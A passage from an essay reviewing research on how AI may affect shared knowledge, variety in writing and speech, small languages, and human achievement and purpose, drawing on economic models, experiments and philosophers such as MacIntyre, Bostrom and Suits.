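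People acquire the two kinds of knowledge together. A programmer tracks down a rare bug to get her own system running, but she also learns something that would help other programmers, and some of it reaches them if she writes it up. She gets very little of the benefit to others, so it doesn't affect how hard she works.

Now suppose an AI can tell her how to fix her own system. She puts in less effort and is better off, as is everyone else who does the same. But together they add less to shared knowledge, which shrinks because the world keeps changing and old knowledge goes out of date. People then gain less from working things out for themselves, so they put in even less effort.

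One can follow the process with a simplified version of the paper's equation and some made-up numbers. Let *X* be the stock of general knowledge, *L* what people's efforts add in one generation, and *D* how fast the world changes. Then

next generation's X = 1 / (D + 1/(X + L)).

If *D* is 0.1 and *X* is 5, people have to add 5 units in each generation to keep the stock at 5. If AI advice leads them to add only 2, the next generation's stock is about 4.1. If people kept adding 2, the stock would settle at about 3.6. In the model, however, they add less as the stock falls, so it ends up lower.

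General knowledge can even fall to zero, which Acemoglu and colleagues call knowledge collapse. AI then gives excellent advice about each case, but nobody has the general knowledge to use it. Whether this can happen depends on how readily people cut back their effort. In the model, the cost of effort rises as effort to some power. If that power is below 1.25, each extra bit of effort costs only slightly more than the last. People then cut back sharply when they get good advice, and a society whose knowledge has fallen far enough will lose all of it. If the advice is accurate enough, this happens however much knowledge the society started with. If the power is above 1.25, knowledge shrinks but never disappears. Economists often assume a power of 2, which would rule out total collapse. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026), a critique of the model, points out that nobody has measured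 how people's effort actually responds.

The less dramatic result, that more accurate AI advice can make people worse off in the long run, is more plausible. It requires only that at some point the loss of shared knowledge outweighs the benefit of better decisions, which can happen without anything close to a collapse. It also depends less on the details of the model than on the basic claim that people learn generally useful things while solving their own problems and would learn fewer of them if they stopped.

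One sign that knowledge is no longer being passed on comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* cites a 25% fall in public knowledge sharing there. Acemoglu and colleagues interpret the site's decline as a likely loss of new knowledge. But if the site had already answered most of the missing questions many times, programmers have lost little. A fall in answers to new and difficult questions would be worrying, but a total cannot show whether that has happened.

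Hollis Robbins raises a different objection in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, arguing that overlapping generations would change the model's results about when knowledge is stable. The model has no old people, because each generation lives for one period and is then replaced by the next. Grandparents often teach without expecting anything back, and they know things that the young have stopped bothering to find out. This could slow a decline considerably, but it would not prevent one for ever, because today's young people will be the grandparents in fifty years and can teach only what they have learned.

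The basic model also assumes that AI contributes no general knowledge, which is already out of date because AI systems now prove new theorems. Acemoglu and colleagues consider a version in which AI does contribute some, and find that knowledge then stops falling before it reaches zero. If AI became better than people at finding general knowledge, the economic problem might disappear. But the model measures knowledge by how well people make decisions, and by that standard the machine-run country is a success, because its bridges stand up. A society could therefore avoid knowledge collapse in the economists' sense and still have a science that none of its members understood.

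Under the proposed remedy, as the MIT Stone Center summarises it, governments would suspend this kind of AI until public knowledge recovered, and then permanently cap its accuracy. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* calls this politically infeasible, and it is hard to imagine a government telling patients that it had deliberately made their medical advice worse. Both papers prefer, or at least welcome, the gentler measure of getting better at collecting and sharing what people find out, which always helps in the model. For example, a hospital could publish the cases in which its doctors overruled the AI and were right.

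Two models suggest that the way AI pools knowledge also affects how well people learn. Andrew Peterson's *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* simulates people who can learn from the full range of sources or, more cheaply, from an AI that leaves out unusual ones. When the AI is 20% cheaper, public beliefs end up 2.3 times further from the truth than when both options cost the same. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) finds that several AI systems trained on local or specialised information reliably improve learning, and that replacing them with a single global one makes learning worse in at least one respect.

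### Whether learning is worth more than its results

All these models treat learning as a cost that people pay in order to get something else. Sasha Mudd, the philosopher-at-large of the British magazine Prospect, thinks this is exactly the attitude that AI encourages. She asks readers to imagine a fully automated future with no accidents and no painful transition, and doubts that we should want to live in it. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

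1. We value AI for its answers and care little about how it arrives at them.
2. We value human intelligence partly for the learning that goes into it, apart from any answers we get at the end.
3. Learning teaches people to put up with frustration, weigh evidence, question their own prejudices and work with those who disagree with them.
4. A society that always takes the shortest route to an answer will do less learning.
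5. Such a society will therefore lose these virtues, however good its answers are.

Mudd says gaining knowledge through learning makes us "the free and civilisation-creating beings that we are", and she thinks a society without the virtues of learning is a worse prospect than rogue AI. She draws on Kant and Mill, who both held that an educated person can think independently, and that this is a large part of being free.

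The third step is convincing, but it does not quite support the second. Patience and fair-mindedness are also results of learning, even if exams do not measure them. If a pill or a good summer camp produced them just as well, the argument so far would give us no reason to prefer algebra. To show that learning has worth of its own, Mudd would need to say that someone who worked out an answer has something that someone who was told it lacks, even if they are equally patient and know the same facts. Many people believe this. Someone who has spent a week on a puzzle usually does not want to be told the solution, although that would give her the knowledge at once.

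The fourth step is also less certain than it looks. People who stop learning one thing often learn another, and chess players still study openings that a phone could look up. A society could have machines do its accounts and let children learn patience by playing the violin. But this would work only if the violin were difficult and the children kept practising, and both are harder to arrange when every other task in their day has a shortcut.

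The New Atlantis' *Offloading Ourselves* (2026), written mainly by Brian J. A. Boyd, is the founding document of a council on AI ethics at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. It takes a similar approach, accepting that jobs, bias and safety are vital concerns but arguing that people should ask who they are and who they hope to become before they ask what to do about AI. This question is useful for examining the economists' model, in which AI changes how much effort people make but never what they want. A teenager who lets a chatbot do her reasoning is also shaping, probably without meaning to, the sort of adult she will be.

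The usual reply is that people have said this about every tool since writing. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells of an Egyptian king who objects to the invention of writing because it will make people forgetful and let them seem wise without being so. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* counts the long record of such alarms as evidence against the new one. On this view, tools shift skill from one activity to another rather than destroying it. Writing weakened memory, but it also gave people history, written law and long mathematical proofs.

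Socrates was partly right that writing weakens memory. In the 1930s the American scholars Milman Parry and Albert Lord recorded illiterate singers in Yugoslavia who composed epics of thousands of lines as they sang. Lord came to think that such singers lost this ability when they learned to rely on a written text. Few people would give up literacy to regain that ability, so the record of past alarms includes some losses that were real but worth accepting.

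The reply also assumes that the skill moves to another person or to another part of the same person's work, as it nearly always has so far. A society that stored its knowledge in books, for example, still had to teach children to read them. But AI can take over the next task as well, as it does when it picks the topic of a student's essay, so it could leave people with no new skill they need to learn. People currently seem to need a fair amount of judgement to use AI well, as the doctors with GPT-4 found, but the skill of helping AI may not be needed for long enough to be passed on.

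People can also decide to keep a skill they no longer need. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching officers to navigate by the stars in the late 1990s, when satellites had made it unnecessary. It started again in 2015 because an enemy might jam or hack the satellites. Restarting was fairly easy, since the sextants and almanacs still existed and other sailors had kept up the skill. A practical reason like the Navy's is harder to find for a skill whose only remaining use is to help people understand their own world.

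## When writing, speech and ideas grow alike

Children could still learn to write and argue, but grow up to write much the same things as one another. *Homogenisation* is a fall in the variety of what a group of people writes, says or thinks. It could make a culture harder to renew, even if everyone can still understand and teach it, because people renew a culture mostly by choosing between different versions of something or combining them.

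Variety gives people alternatives, some of which turn out to be right. During London's cholera epidemic of 1854, most doctors blamed bad air, but John Snow suspected the water, so there was a rival theory to test. Variety also limits the damage when people are wrong. In the 1840s the poor of Ireland mostly grew one kind of potato, the Lumper, and had little else to eat when blight destroyed it. A second medical opinion adds little if both doctors asked the same AI model. People also recognise their own community partly by what it does differently, such as how its members tell a joke or write to a boss.

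Not all variety is worth keeping. A country where everybody accepts that cholera spreads through water is better off than one where views on this vary widely. So evidence that people are writing more alike doesn't by itself show harm.

### How researchers measure similarity

Researchers usually use software to turn each text into a *vector*, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They then calculate the cosine similarity of each pair of texts, which is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles, and average the results.

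Suppose three people each write a story, and two numbers are enough to describe each one: how much it is about the sea and how much it is about family. Readers rate the stories out of 10. The same people then each write another story with ideas from an AI.

| Story | Without AI | Rating | With AI | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 5 | (0.96, 0.28) | 6 |
| B | (0.8, 0.6) | 6 | (0.8, 0.6) | 7 |
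| C | (0, 1) | 4 | (0.6, 0.8) | 6 |

All these vectors have length 1, so the similarity of two stories is the product of their first numbers plus the product of their second numbers. Without AI, the three pairs score 0.8, 0 and 0.6, an average of 0.47. With AI, they score about 0.94, 0.80 and 0.96, an average of 0.90. Every story has improved, which benefits someone who reads only one, but all three are now about a family by the sea. Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, and nobody can explain what each one stands for as simply as in this example.

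A similarity score means little without a baseline, because any two answers to the same question have a good deal in common. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, make this criticism of a well-known 2025 paper by Jiang and colleagues. Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for metaphors involving time and reported that the answers fell into two groups, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". They treated a similarity above 0.8 as a sign of convergence, but Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20% to 32% of pairs of answers that expressed different ideas also scored above 0.8, because they answered the same prompt.

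They did not find that the models were varied. In their own test of 15 newer models, about 80% of the answers about time compared it to a river, though time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried. Jiang and colleagues had collected no answers from people, who may also often compare time to a river. Experiments in which some people write with AI and others without it avoid this problem, because the unaided writers show how varied writing is without AI.

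### Writing with AI

In the best-known of these experiments, reported in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. Some could ask GPT-4 for one opening idea, others for up to five, and the rest had no help. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing who had used AI. Stories by writers who could get up to five ideas scored 8.1% higher for novelty and 9% higher for usefulness, which meant roughly how publishable they were. The less creative writers gained most.

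The AI-aided stories were also more alike. The increase was about a tenth of the range of similarity scores among the unaided stories, so a reader might not have noticed it. Other experiments found larger effects. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* cites a study in which 94% of AI-assisted toy designs overlapped in concept, compared with none of the unaided ones. *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), a review, put the loss of variety at 0.86 standard deviations, which is large. But it pooled only six results, from 1,017 participants, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 1.3.

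The effect depends on what people use AI for. In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, Dong and Yakura (2026) had 644 people write metaphors for experiences such as sitting through a very boring class. Writers who received metaphors from GPT-4o produced a narrower set than writers working alone. Writers who thought of their own metaphor and used AI only to help explain it did not produce a narrower set, but their metaphors and explanations taken together were more alike than those of writers working alone. AI seems to have made this group's prose more uniform without narrowing their ideas.

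Individual writers have little reason to turn down an AI's ideas, because using them usually earns a better rating. In the same experiment, AI-supplied ideas raised the ratings of weak metaphors but did little for the most original ones. People who read the whole set lose out because the metaphors are more alike.

### Why the loss may come late

Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, worked out how variety changes as more people adopt the same AI. If a share *x* of people use it, and difference means 1 minus similarity, then the average difference between two works is

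(1 − x)²H + x²A + 2x(1 − x)M,

where *H* is the average difference between two unaided works, *A* between two AI-aided works, and *M* between one of each. The three terms cover the three kinds of pair one could draw.

Suppose *H* and *M* are both 0.6 and *A* is 0.3. Variety falls only from 0.6 to 0.525 when half the population uses AI, but to 0.3 when everyone does, so the second half to adopt AI causes three times as much loss as the first. If *M* is instead 0.7, meaning that AI-aided work differs more from unaided work than unaided works do from one another, variety rises at first, to 0.62 when a fifth of people use AI. A society could therefore see little loss, or a gain, for some years and still be heading for a large loss later.

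In the experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, variety generally fell as AI adoption rose. One task asked why stars might be disappearing from the sky one by one. People suggested that aliens were draining the stars, or that the world was an illusion whose artist was rubbing them out. Three sample answers from the AI all involved a sheet or wave of dark matter drifting across the galaxy. Variety fell most when people copied the AI's answers, which was also the quickest way to get a good rating. Work that a person and the AI both contributed to was more varied than copied answers, but less varied than unaided work.

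Two experiments found gains. In one, *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas*, Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2024) showed more than 800 people examples from earlier participants or from ChatGPT, then asked them for unusual uses for objects such as a tyre or a shoe. People who saw many AI examples produced more varied ideas, though not more creative ones. Participants saw the AI's ideas but did not work with it, which may explain why the result differs from those of the other studies.

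The other, *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Social Networks* (Shiiku, Marjieh and colleagues, 2025), had people and GPT-4o pass on and elaborate a short story about John, a man locked out of his house while his cat plays with the key. After 25 rounds, networks that mixed people and AI had the most varied stories, and variety had declined in networks of AI alone. Networks of people had the least variety on average, partly because they kept John, his key and his cat, while GPT-4o dropped them and wrote about the cosmos. This kind of faithfulness to the original lowers measured variety, but no tradition could last without it.

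Deliberate effort recovers some of the lost variety. In *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026), people rewarded for originality kept less of the AI's text and wrote more varied pieces, though still less varied than those of people working alone. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) reduced the convergence by drawing story plots from ten AI personas. Switching between companies' models may help less, since *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) cites studies in which writing converged in style even when people used models from different companies.

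On balance, AI makes short pieces of writing more alike when people take their ideas from it, though how much depends a good deal on how they use it. Most participants in the experiments were strangers paid a small amount to write a few sentences. A novelist with a reputation to protect has more reason to avoid sounding like everybody else, but most of what people write is closer to what these participants wrote than to a novel.

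### Indian festivals and American suggestions

Convergence matters more when one community's habits replace another's. For *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024), Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha had 60 Indians and 58 Americans write in English about a favourite food, festival and public figure, and then write to a boss asking for leave. Some got suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed. The average similarity between an Indian's essay and an American's was 0.48 without AI and 0.54 with it. The Indians moved further towards the Americans' usual style than the Americans did towards the Indians'.

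The AI's suggestions tended to reflect Western culture. The first suggestion for food was always pizza or sushi, and for festivals it was always Christmas. Most Indian participants ignored these and wrote about what they liked, but the way they wrote still changed. One person writing about Diwali without AI described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with the family. Another, who used AI, wrote of "happiness and warmth", family gatherings and exchanging gifts, which could also describe Christmas.

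A program that guessed the writer's country was right for 83% of leave requests written without AI and 60% of those written with it. Leave requests aren't about cultural topics such as festivals, so the drop suggests that AI changes how people write as well as what they write about. The study was small, and participants could not ask the model for an Indian style, as a chatbot user could, though few people think to change the default style for an email.

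### Chatbot words in speech

People can paste a chatbot's words into an essay without learning them, so speech is better evidence of what they have taken in. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, studied 737,083 hours of unscripted conversation from podcasts. They looked for words that ChatGPT favours, and used words with a similar earlier history to estimate how common each would have been without ChatGPT. Between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release, "delve" appeared in about 44% more science and technology episodes than expected.

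They also ran an experiment with 496 people, who played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" rather than "cup". Three minutes after the game, the players described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the other word 23%. Only 15 of them had noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary.

These results show that people learn words from machines, but not that their speech has become less varied. Words that ChatGPT uses more than people do became more common, but words it uses less did not become correspondingly rarer. "Delve" later fell below its expected level, after people began to mock it as a sign of AI writing and newer models began using it less. The less noticed "meticulous" and "showcase" have stayed at their higher levels. People can reject a machine's habits if they notice them, but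 the experiment suggests that they usually don't notice.

### When models learn from models

If machines write more of what people read, they will also write more of the text that later models are trained on. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, trained a second on the first one's output, and so on. Given a prompt about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

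This *model collapse* begins with the loss of rare cases. Suppose a word appears in one sentence in a hundred, and the next model learns from 100 sentences written by the previous one. There is a 37% chance that none of them contains the word, in which case the new model never learns it and cannot pass it on. Common words last much longer, so the output can look normal while the unusual parts disappear.

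In that experiment, each generation's data mostly replaced the data before it. When the researchers kept a tenth of the original text in the mix, the damage was much smaller. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), kept all the human data and added each generation's output to it. The errors then stayed within a limit however many generations they ran. A model trained on the original text can relearn words that earlier models lost. Developers keep old text and filter new text, so the jackrabbit result is a poor guide to what will happen to commercial models.

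When a model collapses, the books stay in the library and people go on talking to their children. Culture suffers only if people then learn from the narrower model or stop producing the human text that would correct it. Yakura and colleagues think ongoing human speech offers less protection than it seemed to, because people now pick up language from models and their speech is no longer independent of those models. Old archives are still independent, but they contain no new slang or new ideas.

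### Languages with little text

Most of the world's roughly 7,000 languages have never had much text for a model to learn from. English supplied about 93% of the words in the training data for GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. Newer systems handle many more languages, but they still have little training text for those in which people have published little. Sometimes the text exists but software cannot read it. The essay *Is there a looming Cultural Omnicide?* quotes the Lebanese entrepreneur Ayah Bdeir, who says that "the Arab world is not in the training data", partly because programs struggle to read scanned pages in Arabic.

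Oral cultures lose context as well as words in this process. A transcript of a myth may leave out who has the right to tell it, what time of year it can be told, and which hill the speaker points to. Some communities don't want outsiders to have such stories, so they don't always want to fill the gap in the data.

The essay predicts that about 90% of humanity's culture could die quite soon, but gives no measurement to support this. Its main example is the Marubo, a people of about 2,000 in the Brazilian Amazon who got satellite internet in 2023 and whose young people reportedly stopped learning body painting. A reader replies that the Marubo are suing The New York Times over its report. The example is also about phones and videos rather than AI. Another reader doubts that a culture would die because a model is ignorant of it.

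A more modest worry is that speakers of a small language will get worse help from AI in it and switch to a bigger one, as Cornish families did for practical reasons. A child who can get a patient tutor in English or Portuguese, but only a muddled one in her grandmother's language, has one more reason not to use that language outside the home. Bad machine text can also crowd out the little good text in a small language. MIT Technology Review reported in 2025 that the Greenlandic Wikipedia was to close, after its administrator found that people who did not speak Greenlandic had filled it with poor machine translations. Later models could learn Greenlandic from pages like these, and there are too few speakers to correct every page.

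Good AI in more languages could make writing and ideas more varied, apart from any help it gives in reviving those languages. In Dong and Yakura's study, non-native speakers of English produced more varied metaphors than native speakers. The most varied sets came from those who worked with the AI in their own language and translated at the end. The finding is tentative because only 84 people worked this way, and they chose to rather than being assigned to.

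### Print, broadcasting and English

A common reply is that writing, speech and ideas have grown more alike before, and people still wrote good books. In 1490 the printer William Caxton told of a merchant who asked a woman in Kent for "egges". She called them "eyren", and answered that she spoke no French. Caxton wondered which word to print. Over the next few centuries, printers and schools settled most such questions for everyone. Radio and television later spread a few accents, and English became the language of most science.

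Print also helped some small languages survive. Welsh had a complete printed Bible from 1588, while Cornish had none before it died out as an everyday language, and this is one of the usual explanations for why Welsh lasted. The effect of print depended on whether people printed in the language, and the effect of AI may likewise depend on whether people train models in it. An earlier loss also doesn't show that a further one would be harmless, since each leaves people with fewer alternatives.

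AI also differs from print and broadcasting because it can suggest words to people as they write. A Kentish farmer who read a London newspaper could still write to his brother as he pleased, whereas a system that suggests the next phrase affects the letter too. But AI could also produce more variety than broadcasting did if people asked for it. Every listener to a radio station heard the same programme, while a chatbot can answer each person differently and in any style they request. The experiments suggest that by default people mostly do not ask for this variety.

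### Closed cultures

Some people instead expect AI to make cultures diverge. At present a small religious or political group can't keep its members' attention for long, because it has too few talented writers and film-makers to compete with the outside world. AI could give it thousands of gripping novels that share its values, and a tutor that teaches calculus excellently but never mentions evolution. AI could also monitor everything a child reads and warn the parents. Leaving the mainstream would be easier if nobody needed a job there. Parents would also have more reason to want such protection if outside media were full of AI-made material designed to hook or manipulate their children.

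Better access to evidence may not draw people out of such groups, even if they want their beliefs to be true. If a very clever AI tells someone that the faith central to her life is unfounded, she may well change her AI instead of her faith. Still, the forecast assumes that parents can control what their children see for twenty years, and that the children don't object. No study has yet tested whether AI makes such control easier, whereas several have measured convergence.

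Both forecasts can come true. If each group had its own AI, its members might grow more alike while the groups grew further apart, and the average similarity across the population might hardly change. To detect this, researchers would need to measure variety within groups and between groups separately, as Agarwal and colleagues did. They found people becoming more alike both within each country and across the two, but all their participants used the same model with the same settings.

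A closed group might be very good at understanding its culture and passing it on. Renewing the culture would be harder, because members would rarely encounter outside ideas to borrow, and the AI that kept those ideas out could also discourage new ones from within the group.

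## Achievement and purpose when machines do the work better

Children in a closed group usually know what they are supposed to do with their lives. Outside such groups, many people get much of that knowledge from their work, which machines may come to do better. People who worry about this often say AI could take the meaning out of life, but they use "meaning" for at least three things. One is *purpose*, which a person has when there is something she has good reason to do. Another is the worth of an *achievement*, such as finishing a novel or delivering a baby. A third is a community's *shared understanding* of what people's actions count as, which the Crow largely lost when they could no longer count coups.

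A person can have purpose without achievement, or the reverse. Someone who looks after a sick parent has a purpose but may never do anything that others would call an achievement, while a retired champion may have won many trophies but have nothing left to work towards. Both purpose and achievement usually depend on shared understanding. Nobody can defend a doctoral thesis or be a good godmother unless other people know what a thesis or a godmother is. Growing enough to eat is an exception, because even a hermit could have that purpose.

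### What makes something an achievement

Danaher and Nyholm (2020), in *Automation, work and the achievement gap*, list four things that affect how great an achievement is:

- the value of the result, although a result of no particular value, such as winning at Go, can still count;
- how far the person brought it about other than by luck, which rules out winning the lottery;
- what it cost her in effort, time, training or stress;
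- how freely she chose to do it.

Competence is not on the list, but it matters because skill takes years to acquire and makes a result depend less on luck. Danaher and Nyholm would judge an achievement overall, without requiring it to satisfy every item. For example, Mozart may have composed an opera with less effort than a lesser composer would need, and someone forced at gunpoint to run a marathon has still run one.

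Danaher and Nyholm argue that automation weakens all of these except free choice, which most workers have little of anyway. Workers replaced by machines lose them at once. Those who keep their jobs may end up maintaining the machines or following their instructions, like warehouse staff who walk routes planned by an algorithm. People who supervise machines keep more of the credit, but there are few such jobs, and even AlphaGo's programmers did not think of its winning moves. Danaher and Nyholm call the result an *achievement gap* and compare it to the better-known "responsibility gap", where a machine does harm and nobody seems to be to blame.

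### A doctor who approves an AI's diagnosis

Suppose a family doctor photographs a mole. An AI system identifies it as a melanoma and recommends surgery, the doctor approves the recommendation after a minute's reading, and the patient lives. The result is as valuable as ever, but the doctor's credit for it depends on what she would have done if the system had been wrong. She deserves much more credit if she examined the mole herself and would have caught a mistake than if she would have approved whatever the system recommended. The hospital's records would show the same approval in both cases.

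Carefully checking the AI's work may not preserve the doctor's achievement either. In the diagnosis trial that Sánchez reviewed, doctors using GPT-4 scored well below GPT-4 on its own. If the same is true of diagnosing moles, a doctor who trusts her own judgement over the AI's is making her patients worse off.

Scripter (2024), in *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, accepts that doctors would lose the achievement of diagnosis, but doubts that medicine would contain less achievement overall. He describes two kinds of gain. In *achievement spread*, a tool lets more people do something valuable, so that a doctor in rural West Virginia can recognise cancers as reliably as a specialist in New York. In an *achievement swap*, the tool frees time for other worthwhile tasks, such as planning treatment or comforting the patient. An economist told Scripter that statistical software had brought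 about such a swap in his field, replacing difficult and tedious calculation with thinking about models, which is also difficult but more enjoyable.

Swaps are easy to believe in, because most people who have used a spreadsheet have made one. Spread is more doubtful. More patients survive, which matters far more than who gets the credit, but the rural doctor now has a smaller share in saving them. Scripter agrees that curing a disease would be no achievement if a technology let anybody cure any disease with a touch. He replies that diagnosis is only one of a doctor's tasks and that the others are still hard, which is a good answer only as long as AI is bad at those other tasks.

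He is more convincing about the warehouse, where workers have lost autonomy. The software sets their route, and their employer can punish them for leaving it. But choosing which aisle to walk down was never much of an achievement, and they would gain little pride from getting the choice back.

### Practices and the goods inside them

Alasdair MacIntyre's *After Virtue* (1981) offers an explanation of why some activities are worth doing well even though nobody needs the result. MacIntyre defines a *practice* as a complex, cooperative activity with its own standards of excellence. Chess, farming, physics and architecture are practices, but bricklaying by itself is not. *Internal goods* can be had only by taking part in a practice, while external goods, such as money and prestige, are available in other ways.

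MacIntyre imagines paying a child in sweets to play chess, with more sweets if she wins. As long as she wants only the sweets, she has every reason to cheat if she can get away with it. Later she may come to enjoy the analysis and imagination that chess demands. She then has no reason to cheat, because she would be defeating herself and not her opponent. A chess program cannot take this good away from her, any more than a stronger human player could. *Missing the point?* (2026) points to another of MacIntyre's examples, portrait painting, whose internal goods include excellent portraits and the good of living as a painter. A machine might supply the portraits, but people would still have to paint to have the good of living as a painter.

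Practices also need institutions. In a chapter on *After Virtue*, Angier (2023) explains that MacIntyre uses the word for formal organisations that pursue external goods. Chess clubs, hospitals and universities raise money, pay staff and train beginners. MacIntyre feared that such organisations would corrupt the practices they housed, and thought people needed justice, courage and truthfulness to resist this corruption. AI could also make a practice unnecessary to the institution that houses it.

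A literary translator who spends a morning finding an English equivalent for a Russian pun gains an internal good, a reward that comes from doing the work itself, and no program can take it from her. But if programs translated novels as well as she did, publishers would stop paying her and universities might close their courses. In thirty years, hardly anyone might be able to tell a beginner whether a translation was good. The internal good would still exist in principle, but few people could reach it. Amateurs might keep translation going, as they do choral singing, if enough of them took it seriously.

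AI threatens practices that serve other people more than it threatens chess, which two friends can keep playing without harming anyone even if a machine plays better. A doctor who diagnoses worse than a machine harms her patients if she switches it off. She cannot preserve the internal goods of medicine that way, because the point of medicine is to heal people.

Research lies somewhere between the two. O'Brien (2025) argues in *All Play and No Work?* that if AI could do science, philosophy and art more efficiently, human work in these fields might become pointless, and that this would be harder to put right than the loss of merely useful work. In *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life* (2025), the philosopher Harvey Lederman says he was once tempted by a similar thought about discovery. He gave it up after imagining that aliens had discovered penicillin thousands of years before Alexander Fleming.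 Lederman thinks Fleming's life would be no worse for it, so what matters is the good a discovery does rather than who made it first.

The example does show that being first matters little. But Fleming could not have asked the aliens for the answer, whereas a scientist in Lederman's imagined future could quickly get hers from a machine. The example does not show whether finding it herself would still be worth years of her life. Lederman does allow that understanding some truths is good in itself, whoever found them first. That would give people a reason to study mathematics, though more to read proofs than to look for them.

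### Bostrom's solved world

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Nick Bostrom, known for his work on existential risk, asks what people would do if AI turned out extremely well. His website describes a "post-instrumental" condition in which no practical purpose requires human effort, and people can also reshape human nature as they like. Losing paid work would be the smaller problem, because people could still keep fit, learn French and bring up children. Bostrom worries that these activities would lose their point too, because tiny machines could keep people's muscles in shape while they slept, another device could put French straight into their brains, and a robot could look after their children without ever losing patience.

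The difficulty comes from the ordinary idea that a person has a reason to make an effort only if it helps bring about something worth having. If there is always a quicker and better way to get that thing, the effort looks like a waste of time.

One answer is that people could simply enjoy themselves, and if they could redesign their own minds, they could also get rid of boredom. One reader of Lederman's essay, who had been retired for over four years, wrote that he watched films, played video games and did not look for meaning, and was happy. He may be right about himself, but pleasure would only let people do without a purpose, not give them one. Many people would also not want to give up caring about their children in exchange for a permanent good mood.

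Relationships are a better answer, because it often matters who does something. A widow wants her brother to speak at the funeral even if a machine would write a better speech. Friends don't usually ask whether they are the best available company. But Bostrom suggests that loving parents might hand over much of child-rearing to a robot that did it better. Lederman replies that many of the needs involved are small, and that the value of looking after one another might outweigh doing it less well. That seems right for bedtime stories but not for treating meningitis. A child might also prefer the robot's bedtime stories, and then her father would have less to do for her, though he would still love her.

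Other purposes come from tradition or from particular people. *A solved world*, a review in the American publication Arena Magazine, mentions Bostrom's suggestions of honouring the traditions of our elders and of a "gift of purpose" from a friend who needs us, personally, to do something. Some Jewish traditions create a purpose of the first kind, because certain prayers require ten adults (ten men in Orthodox communities) and the tenth person is needed however well a machine could recite the words. A grandmother who wants her grandson to play the piano at her ninetieth birthday gives him a purpose of the second kind, because he has a reason to practise even if she could listen to a recording instead.

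Such purposes survive superhuman machines better than most, but nobody can create them alone. The tenth worshipper has a purpose because his congregation understands the service and cares about it. If people passed on the words without knowing what they were for, his attendance would lose that purpose.

### Games and chosen difficulty

The philosopher Bernard Suits proposed another answer in *The Grasshopper* (1978), long before Bostrom. He defined playing a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A golfer could drop the ball into the hole by hand, but she accepts rules against doing so because they make golf possible. Suits imagined a utopia in which machines met every need, and argued that games would be the only thing left to do.

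In *Automation and Utopia*, Danaher (2019) says that work is bad for most people most of the time and that we should hurry to make humans obsolete at it. But he also thinks that automating the rest of life threatens achievement, and one of his proposals is a society built around games in virtual worlds. He even sees something to learn from Japan's *hikikomori*, people who shut themselves away at home, though he grants that many regard this as a serious mental health condition (*In Defence of the Post-Work Future*). In a post for IEET, an American institute that studies emerging technologies, he draws on the philosopher Thomas Hurka, who argued that doing something difficult can be good in itself. If Hurka is right, winning a hard game is an achievement even though the goal is trivial.

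Making a task harder by choice can produce real achievements where there is a community to recognise them. Danaher and Nyholm seem to rule this out, since they say that nobody earns extra praise by making a task arbitrarily harder. A removal man who carried a piano upstairs on one leg would look foolish. Golf is different because other people have accepted the same rules, know how hard the shots are and can tell a good shot from a lucky one. The Victorian mathematician William Shanks, whom Lederman discusses, spent years calculating by hand a table of reciprocals that a machine could produce in a day by the 1940s. Anyone who began such a table by hand now would seem eccentric, but competitors at mental arithmetic do not, because they have rules, rivals and an audience.

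Games are less good at supplying purpose than achievement. A lifeguard who swims out to a drowning boy is doing something that matters to him, and she can't stop just because she is bored. Lifeguards also hold races in which they pretend to rescue a teammate. The races take the same skill and perhaps more effort, but nobody drowns if she gives up. Suppose that a drone could reach the boy sooner. It would be monstrous for her to wave it away so that she could go on being needed. A government could ban the drones to protect her job, but she would then know that the ban put children in more danger for the sake of her self-respect.

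But games do create some needs. A goalkeeper who fails to turn up on Saturday lets down her ten teammates, even though they need her only because they all chose to play football. Effort towards a challenge that a group has chosen is therefore closer to needed effort than effort towards a challenge that one person has set herself.

Suits doubted that people would be satisfied in his utopia. He imagined two citizens, one who builds houses by hand and one who works on scientific problems that computers have already solved. When they realise that they are only playing, they might decide that such a life is not worth living. They might persuade themselves that hand-built houses are better, then persuade everyone else, and finally ban the machines.

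One of Lederman's readers agreed that most people need goals beyond games, and thought only academics could believe otherwise. Lederman replied that academics love their jobs and may be worse than most people at living without them. Nobody can settle this yet, because people have only ever had hobbies in a world where other things needed doing.

### Whether people have much to lose

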